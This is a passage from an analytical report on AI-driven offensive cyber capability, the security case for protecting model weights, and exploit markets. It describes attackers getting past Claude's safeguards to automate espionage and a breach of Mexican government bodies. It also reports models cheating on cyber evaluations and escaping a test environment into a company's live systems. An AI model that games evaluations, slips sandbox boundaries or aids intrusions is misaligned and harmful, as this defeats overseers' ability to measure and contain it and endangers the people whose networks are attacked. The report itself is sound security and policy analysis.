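Another drawback is secrecy. In *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, Frazier (2026) complains that the public learned of the June order from Anthropic, not from the government. Frazier adds that no company could have planned for the order and that officials singled out one developer when others sold models with similar abilities. The order initially covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which brought the state into the running of a private laboratory. Security clearances like those Arnold proposes would go further. The number of AI researchers and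 developers moving to the United States has already fallen by 89% since 2017, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Rules that shut foreigners out of the best research would give them another reason to stay away.

In practice, it is hard to separate state protection of model weights from restrictions on who can use the model. Supporters of protection can fairly point out that the June order restricted customers and did nothing to stop thieves, and that a government could help a company vet staff and isolate its servers without cutting off any users. But Washington cut off access in 2026 under the same export-control law it had used in January 2025 to cover the weights of the most advanced closed models, in a rule it later withdrew. Officials who regard a model as a weapon are also likely to want control over its use, not just protection for its weights.

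### What would change a sceptic's mind

Sceptics who expect open-weight models to make theft pointless would have to reconsider if, for a year or more, closed models continued to write exploits that open ones could not. Those who think renting access is enough would have reason to doubt it if a rival state took large risks to steal a model's weights while it could still buy access to the model. The theft would show that the state valued possession much more.

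A state operation that got into several well-maintained networks through zero-days found by a model would be strong evidence against the argument that stresses old flaws and weak passwords. The argument about intelligence services is harder to test, because outsiders would have to learn that a service had run many more successful operations against difficult targets after it acquired a model, without hiring many more people.

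The former penetration tester's essay rejects the charge of exaggeration, but says that more open-source projects reporting almost nothing from Mythos scans would be a reason to reconsider. Sceptics would have reason to reconsider if software maintainers reported, with false alarms counted, that a restricted model had found serious flaws in code the best public models had already searched.

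## What AI systems have found

In early October 2024, an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. It was the agent's first discovery in real software, according to Google Project Zero (2024), the vulnerability research team that built Big Sleep with Google DeepMind. By April 2026, Anthropic was writing about thousands of flaws. Most published totals count flaws, but the case for state protection depends on working exploits for well-defended targets, for which the record is shorter and begins later.

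### From one flaw to five hundred

Big Sleep used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to look for variants, which are new instances of mistakes that programmers had already corrected. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, considers language models well suited to this work, which is narrower than searching a program for any flaw. Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, and the developers fixed it the day they heard of it, before it reached a release. In July 2025 Google announced another SQLite flaw, which affected released versions and scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity. Google found it before anyone could exploit it, as The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reported.

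DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a larger test, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems had to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software. In the semifinal, the systems found 22 planted flaws, or 37% of the total, and one real flaw, again in SQLite (DARPA, 2024). In the final a year later, seven systems searched 54 million lines of code and found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, along with 18 real ones, one of which maintainers had discovered independently. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) originally gave the planted total as 70, and some accounts still use that figure. Because the organisers knew which flaws they had planted, they could also count the nine that every system missed, which nobody can do for a search of ordinary software.

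DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but a successful task could be as little as one correct report or patch. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, with only $82,000 going to language models. The total comes to roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, although the teams were duplicating one another's work. DARPA then offered the teams $1.4 million in further prizes for searching critical software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

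While the finalists had built elaborate systems for the contest, Anthropic got its February 2026 results from a general-purpose model with ordinary tools. Its researchers put Opus 4.6 in an isolated environment with debuggers and fuzzers, which bombard software with random inputs, and gave it no special instructions. The model found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic checked every one to make sure the model had not invented it, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Other companies were also finding flaws in heavily audited software. Intel 471 notes that AISLE's system reportedly discovered all 12 zero-days patched in January 2026 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

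*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 Firefox files and sent 112 reports to Mozilla, which makes the browser. The model found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

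The researchers then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. It succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits were crude and worked only because the test environment lacked Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that keeps an attack on the browser from spreading to the rest of the computer. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that defenders had the advantage, but doubted it would last long.

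### Mythos Preview and working exploits

A month later, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the Firefox experiment with the new model. It produced a working exploit 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. They report that Opus 4.6 had generally had a near-zero success rate at writing exploits on its own.

The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, all on flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and the sandbox was missing from this test too. It shows a huge improvement over Opus 4.6 on the same task. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, described it as 181 usable attacks, but it does not mean there are 181 ways into the browser that people use.

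Another comparison covered about 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic graded the crashes each model caused on a five-level scale, where the top level meant complete control over what the program did next. Opus 4.6's best result was a single crash at the third level. Mythos Preview reached the top level on ten fully patched targets.

To look for zero-days, the researchers gave the model a program in an isolated environment and asked it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a further copy then judged whether each report was real and important. People rarely intervened after the first request. The results Anthropic described varied a great deal in what an attacker could do with them:

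| Target | What Mythos Preview found | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | A 27-year-old flaw | Crash a machine remotely |
| FFmpeg, a video-processing library | A 16-year-old flaw | Probably little, because an exploit would be hard to write |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A 17-year-old flaw | Take complete control of some servers over the internet |
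| Linux, attacked from outside | Many flaws | Nothing shown: several thousand scans yielded no working remote exploit |
| Linux, attacked from an ordinary user's account | Sets of two to four flaws that work together | Take complete control of the machine |
| Web browsers | Flaws in every major browser | In one case, use four flaws together to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's |

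The OpenBSD search took 1,000 runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

FreeBSD is the clearest case of a model both finding a flaw and writing the exploit for it. Mythos Preview did so with no human help after the initial request, whereas Opus 4.6 had managed to exploit the same flaw only with human guidance. But Carlini and colleagues call the flaw unusually exploitable, because the defences that would normally have blocked an exploit happened not to apply. In Linux, by contrast, layers of defence stopped the model from carrying out a remote attack, although it had found flaws that an attacker could reach remotely.

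The four-flaw browser exploit is closer to what an intelligence service would want, since it got past the barrier that the Firefox test had left out. It is also harder for outsiders to assess. The browser makers had not yet patched the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published digital fingerprints of some of its documents so that outsiders can later check that it had them in April. The model found the browser flaws and built the first stage of several attacks by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make some of those attacks more severe.

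Mythos Preview was also good at exploiting known vulnerabilities. Given a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote successful exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day to write and cost under $2,000. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

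Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, other developers should get similar abilities as their models improve.

By its own assessment, OpenAI has reached a similar point. In September it announced that its Astra model had crossed its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get the model's most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company's own threshold is weaker evidence than a list of exploits that others can check, and it cannot be compared with Anthropic's totals.

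### How to read the counts

Anthropic's claim in April to have found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities was partly an extrapolation. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand, agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and coming within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the remaining reports were as accurate, Anthropic had more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not have been representative.

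Software maintainers usually confirm only some of the reports they receive as vulnerabilities. In the Firefox project, they confirmed 22 of 112, or about 20%. For curl, the rates were 20% for Mythos Preview and 11% for Anthropic's scanning service. Carlini and colleagues state that all 112 Firefox reports described real bugs, but as with curl, most of the bugs were not relevant enough to security to count as vulnerabilities. Mozilla had also encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes of uncertain importance, which lowered the share of confirmed vulnerabilities.

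Confirmation rates also depend on the type of flaw. Anthropic concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because standard tools can check automatically whether such an error is real. No comparable tool exists for logic errors, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview finds many of these too, but acknowledge that they have no near-perfect way to check them. A high confirmation rate for memory errors is therefore weak evidence of a high rate for other flaws.

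Totals also count all flaws equally, though some are much more useful to an attacker than others. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, which doesn't help a spy who wants to read documents, while the FreeBSD flaw lets an attacker take a machine over.

Vulnerabilities can also be measured by the money they expose to theft, rather than by their number. In December 2025 Anthropic tested models on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, which thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 found vulnerabilities worth a combined $4.6 million. Dollar value is a poor measure for espionage, where a flaw's value depends on whose computer it gives access to. For the strategic argument, the best public measure is probably the number of working exploits against fully defended, up-to-date software. Anthropic has described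 dozens of these at most, though Opus 4.6 had produced almost none two months earlier.

### Weaknesses in encryption itself

Some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April were in encryption software. Programmers had made mistakes in implementing sound algorithms, and a patch can correct such mistakes. A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics is more serious. It affects every program that uses the algorithm, and fixing it means replacing the algorithm everywhere. Even then, an adversary who has recorded old encrypted messages may be able to read them.

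Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a weakness of this kind in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. The model took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, which cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on organising the work.

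Anthropic says the attack cuts HAWK's key strength in half. Cryptographers measure strength as a power of two, so this reduces the work of breaking HAWK by far more than half. Breaking the smallest version should have taken about 2⁶⁴ operations, and the new attack needs about 2³⁸, some 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would make it much less appealing. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme. HAWK was not yet in use, so no working system was at risk.

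Anthropic announced a second result at the same time, which cost about as much and concerned AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview sped up the best attack of its type on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack remains wholly impractical and does not work on the full cipher.

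The model's early runs on AES ended with messages that there was nothing easy left to find, and it needed a few prompts to keep working. It then reached the main result in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct. An attack like the one on HAWK is much easier to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers a key. A rival that stole a model to find cryptographic attacks would need mathematicians to check its output, or would have to stick to attacks that it could test by running them.

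The autumn's results concerned RSA, one of the oldest and most widely used forms of encryption. An RSA key is secure as long as nobody can factor a very large number into the two primes that produce it. In September, Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips, and factored an 896-bit challenge number. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that this took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one chip running for 30 years. The result came from faster engineering, not a new weakness in RSA. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that ordinary computers still cannot factor RSA-2048.

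In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older key size. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and factor keys with less computation. Antipov (2026), writing for the Russian security site SecurityLab in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, puts the reduction in computation at a factor of 3.5. The article's title gives the number of requests needed for one forgery as four billion. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, so the discovery matters to organisations that never replaced their old keys.

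### The findings that nobody has published

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography".

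The NSA sounded more alarmed in a separate notice that day to owners of systems that hold classified information. It told them to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, and warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two announcements.

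They are compatible, though, on a close reading. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the significant threat comes from the AI discoveries combined with quantum computing. The NSA adds that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. An agency whose information must stay secret for decades may have good reason to hurry even if nobody can break its encryption today. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and saw "no immediate threat".

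On 5 December the companies identified themselves as Anthropic and OpenAI. They announced jointly that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. The companies named no algorithm and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Both had expected to replace their own encryption in several years' time and now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

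The agencies denied a threat that is both immediate and widespread, and the companies denied an immediate threat to the public. Neither announcement rules out what a well-funded state might do to a few chosen targets, now or in some years, but nobody has published evidence of such an attack. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' wording as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent.

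Outsiders have tried to guess which algorithms the companies meant, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects their attempts. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were both affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on a common type of elliptic curve. Schneier had heard from a source that one such curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for weaknesses nobody can yet exploit in practice. None of this is confirmed. Soghoian also warns against confusing the secret findings with Anthropic's research on post-quantum cryptography, published on 30 November, which outside cryptographers judged no threat to anything in use.

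These findings strengthen the case for state protection in one respect. A practical attack on widely used encryption would be worth far more to an intelligence service than a flaw in one program, and unreleased models found the weaknesses, so a rival could not have paid to use the same ability. The companies have tightened security around their most capable models. But a mathematical attack, once found, may fit in a few pages, so a spy who wanted this one would do better to steal the researchers' notes than several terabytes of weights. The weights would be useful to the spy mainly for finding other attacks.

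## What AI agents have done inside networks

An agent inside somebody else's network must find its way around unfamiliar machines without alerting their owner. If agents cannot do this work, a state that stole a model would gain a supply of exploits but would still need skilled people to use them. Most of the public evidence comes from two real campaigns and tests on cyber ranges. There is also a disputed claim about American classified systems.

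### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that attackers had largely automated with Claude. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the group built a framework around Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A person entered a target, and several copies of Claude divided up the work. They could resume an interrupted job without anyone having to reconstruct it. At peak, they made several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

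The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into the network, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the plan. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours, and a person needed five to twenty minutes to check the results.

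Anthropic inferred from the speed, number and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, so the figure measures labour, not judgement. People still chose the targets and decided when to take a risk. Anthropic also has evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer operations. Claude therefore replaced many of the hackers needed for the middle stages of the campaign, but not the organisation that set its goals and could use the results.

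The group got into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. It used ordinary tools and did little advanced exploit development, so the campaign is evidence that AI agents can do work that would otherwise need human operators, but not that they can develop zero-day exploits.

False claims like Claude's, such as passwords that did not work and "critical" discoveries that were already public, would make it harder for a thief to benefit from running many copies of a model at once. The case for state protection assumes that a thief can do this, but ten times as many copies will produce ten times as many claims to check. Unless models become more reliable or learn to check one another, a thief with plenty of chips would soon run short of people to check the claims.

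### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Anthropic did not publish any indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other defenders could have used to look for the same intruders. Heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the security expert Kevin Beaumont criticised the company for this, and that the researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure a "marketing stunt". Check Point Research, part of the Israeli security company Check Point, notes that only Anthropic's monitoring of its own service had detected the activity. Nobody outside Anthropic could therefore confirm the 80 to 90 percent figure or the link to China. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

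Other critics thought the feat itself was unlikely. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, did not believe that the attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. According to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, several researchers thought that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools.

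The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, telling a worried US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun was not neutral either.

The complaint about missing evidence is still valid, but the doubts about what agents can do now look much weaker. Within six months, a model had completed an entire simulated attack without human help, and investigators had recovered detailed records of another real campaign.

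### One attacker and nine Mexican government bodies

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into nine Mexican government bodies. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, found the attacker's files, including long conversations with Claude. Check Point Research describes a single operator who wrote 1,088 prompts over 34 sessions, which led the AI to execute 5,317 commands. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to a small group instead.

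The totals average about five commands per prompt, so a person was evidently directing Claude throughout, much more closely than the operators in Anthropic's account, who let Claude work for hours between approvals. Claude still generated and executed about 75% of the activity on the remote machines, according to Live Science. The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to turn data from 305 internal servers into 2,597 reports, which the attacker then gave to Claude.

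Gambit reports that the attacker took 195 million taxpayer records, 15.5 million vehicle records and millions of property records. The taxpayer figure is larger than Mexico's population, so it cannot be a count of living people. *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal, adds that the researchers found evidence that the attacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. The attacker seemed to want government employees' identities, and Gambit did not think a foreign government was involved.

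Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for proof of authorisation and refused to build some tools. But the attacker had initially got past its safeguards in only 40 minutes, and the later refusals did not stop the campaign.

Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that anyone had broken into its systems. OpenAI said its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the requests it recognised as violations. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention. But Claims Journal reports that Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved. The case is much better documented than GTG-1002.

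A second company, the industrial security firm Dragos, examined part of the evidence: more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility that serves Monterrey. Its report, *AI in the Breach*, describes how the attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial equipment, recognised it as an important target without any prompting about such systems, and tried to log in. The attempts failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the equipment.

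Every attack technique Dragos saw in the files was already public, but Claude built and repaired the attacker's tools in hours rather than the traditional days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new abilities against industrial equipment, but make it easier for someone already inside the office network to notice that equipment.

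One attacker used rented models and public techniques to obtain a country's tax records, which a foreign intelligence service would value. The case shows how much harm such models can do in poorly defended networks, but it is weak evidence that attackers need stolen weights to enter those networks.

### Complete attacks on simulated networks

Real campaigns become known only when somebody detects them, and investigators seldom learn how often the agents failed. On a cyber range, testers can give each model the same network and count the steps it completes.

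Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on a realistic simulation of an attack on a company. By early 2026, the best public model completed more than half of the simulation, nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, but none finished it. A full attempt cost about £65. The models did much worse in phases that required them to manage several processes at once or for which they had little training data, such as working out how a finished program works.

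A month later, one model did finish a comparable test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test range called The Last Ones, where going from first scouting to full control of a corporate network takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22, and that Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts.

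GPT-5.5 soon did the same in two out of ten attempts, according to Axios. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised GPT-5.5's score to three and reported a higher score for a newer version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes two versions of Mythos Preview, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Woodward and Rogoyski report the July results from a joint British and American assessment.

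| Model | Results published | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None |
| Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May 2026 | 2, then 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| Strongest closed models | July 2026 | 6 or 7 |

By July the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and one open-weight model, Kimi K3, had also finished the network once. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would probably have got weaker results. Those safeguards would not hinder someone who stole the weights, because they would remain on the developer's servers. The July scores are therefore the right ones for judging what stolen weights are worth, although they predate OpenAI's Astra.

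AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an organisation with industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the office computers before reaching it. The newer version was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In the real attack in Monterrey, Claude failed at the link between the office network and the equipment. Neither that attack nor the April failure therefore tested what a model could do with the equipment.

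Shorter tests of single skills no longer separate the best models. AISI's self-contained tasks each require a model to find and exploit one weakness, and the longest would take an expert eight to twelve hours. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit. Both models still failed a substantial share of their attempts on The Last Ones. They seem to have had more trouble sustaining a long operation than with any single skill it required, though the range also takes longer than any of the single tasks.

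Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so a state with large data centres could get more from the same model than the range scores indicate.

### What a range leaves out

AISI's ranges are easier than most real networks. The model starts with access to the network, so it does not have to break in. The networks are small and contain deliberate weaknesses. They have no active defenders and lack the usual security software, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

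The success rates are hard to apply to real operations because the ranges lack alarms. A model that takes over a range in six attempts out of ten would, if the attempts were independent, succeed at least once in three tries about 94% of the time. A failed attempt on a range only uses up tokens, but in a real ministry the first failure might alert the security staff, who would close the way in and look for other intruders. A spy who needs something from that particular ministry cannot move on to another target, as an attacker with thousands of possible victims can.

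*AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges, partly fills this gap because its tests include defensive pressure. Agents based on frontier models completed a fair part of the attacks, and some broke in and then compromised internal machines. But they often missed less obvious ways in, and their results varied a lot between runs of the same test. They also touched honeypots (decoy systems that defenders set up to catch intruders) and left other warning signs. This agrees with the British finding that models' attacks were noisy, which is a serious weakness in espionage. The weakness may not last, since a developer or a thief could train a model to be quieter, and the agents in these tests were already out of date by the autumn.

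In July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets credit for a step by exploiting a weakness in the test has not shown that it could take that step in a real network. Cheating can therefore make scores too high, while token limits make them too low, and the two errors may not cancel out.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got from a test environment into Hugging Face's live systems, which shows that agents can also enter a working company's network when nobody has told them to attack it.

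### Senator Warner and the classified systems

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command.

An anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which appears in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together as part of Project Glasswing, the company's programme for securing critical software. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that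 time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) describes the test as a red-team exercise, in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points, and not a breach by outsiders.

The two accounts agree on the speed but differ on what the model did. Warner was relaying a general's account in a brief remark at a hearing on another subject, and may have simplified "found ways in" to "broke in". The official may equally have had reasons to downplay what happened. Nobody has published how many systems the test covered, what access the model started with, or whether anyone was defending the systems.

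Governments generally keep classified networks separate from the internet, so the testers presumably gave Mythos a connection, or perhaps copies of the software, that a foreign intelligence service would first have to obtain. The test would be the best evidence so far that a model can defeat the kind of target for which states have hoarded zero-days if Mythos broke into most of the systems from a realistic starting position. But it may have only listed flaws, which it had already done in browsers and operating systems.

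## The price of a model that finds zero-days

Governments bought exploits long before models could write them, so part of what a stolen model would produce already has a market price. That price gives a rough idea of what the weights are worth to a thief. It also affects whether a leading state needs to steal a model, since the state might be able to buy the exploits it wants.

### Who buys exploits, and what they offer

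Government agencies buy some exploits directly from specialist companies and others through brokers, who collect them from independent researchers. Companies that sell ready-made spying tools to governments also need a steady supply, and in 2025 they overtook state espionage groups as the main identified users of zero-days, according to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* (2026). Software makers pay for flaws in their own products through bug bounties, and criminals trade exploits on underground forums.

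These buyers want different things. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four products: the flaw itself, a proven way to use it, a chain of exploits that takes over a whole device, and access to a particular target's data. A bounty programme pays for the flaw to fix it. A broker wants a finished chain and the researcher's silence, because a patch would make the purchase worthless. Fortune (2016) reported that one buyer, Exodus Intelligence, offered researchers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet.

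Published offers for exploits have risen steeply. Zerodium, a broker, offered $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2015 and $2.5 million for an Android one by 2019. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Crowdfense, a much better-funded Dubai broker, then outbid Zerodium, while faster updates from Apple and Google shortened how long exploits worked. In 2024 Crowdfense set aside $30 million for purchases. Apple's own top reward rose tenfold in nine years, and the blog mejba.me calculates that bonuses can take it above $5 million.

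| Date | Who named the price | Product | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone exploit | $1 million offered |
| 2016 | Apple | Flaws in its own products | Up to $200,000 offered |
| 2019 | Zerodium | Android chain | Up to $2.5 million offered |
| 2023 | Operation Zero, a Russian broker | Phone chain | Up to $20 million offered |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android chain | Up to $5 million offered |
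| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone chain | Up to $7 million offered |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone takeover by text message, with no action by the owner | Up to $9 million offered |
| October 2025 | Apple | iPhone takeover with no action by the owner | $2 million offered, before bonuses |
| May 2026 | Forum seller | WordPress exploit | $105,000 asked |
| May 2026 | Forum seller | Microsoft Exchange exploit | $200,000 asked |

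Most of these figures are offers, and a broker who offers $20 million pays nothing until someone accepts. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades the evidence for famous prices and does not count Zerodium's or Operation Zero's offers as confirmed sales. It rates the evidence as stronger for the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for unlocking an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers.

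Exploits have probably sold for much less than the published price lists suggest. People in the trade told Ablon and Bogart (2017), for the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, that sellers often exaggerate their prices to anyone who might publish them. Most exploits sold to governments at the time cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and some cost as much as $300,000. Even complete iPhone exploit chains rarely reached $1 million.

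Since Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, much more evidence has come out about the cost of finding flaws than about what buyers pay for them. The forum prices in the table, which Positive Technologies collected a month later for *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), are only asking prices. According to *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026), there were prominent stories by August about a glut of AI-generated vulnerabilities, but people in the business were still arguing about what AI would do to the market.

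The cost of finding software flaws with AI has fallen. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes a test of seven generally available models on one critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The models could not find the flaw in May, but one found it for $43 in July and another for $4 in September. Xint sells AI vulnerability discovery, and its test covered only one flaw. In October the security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to build a complete Chrome exploit in six days. The exploit combined three flaws, all since fixed, and could run an attacker's code on Windows. The $250,000 figure in The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) appears to be Google's top reward for such an exploit.

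Labour was never the main part of an exploit's price, so cheaper discovery does not necessarily make exploits cheaper. Ablon and Bogart estimated that it took about 30 days to find a vulnerability and 22 to write the exploit, or roughly $30,000 of work for a developer earning $150,000 a year. Their estimate excluded failed searches and equipment, but they still concluded that most of the price reflected scarcity. A model that saved only wages would therefore save its owner little. Prices should fall substantially once many more people can produce the same exploits, or once the biggest customers can make their own.

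### Eight tools from Trenchant

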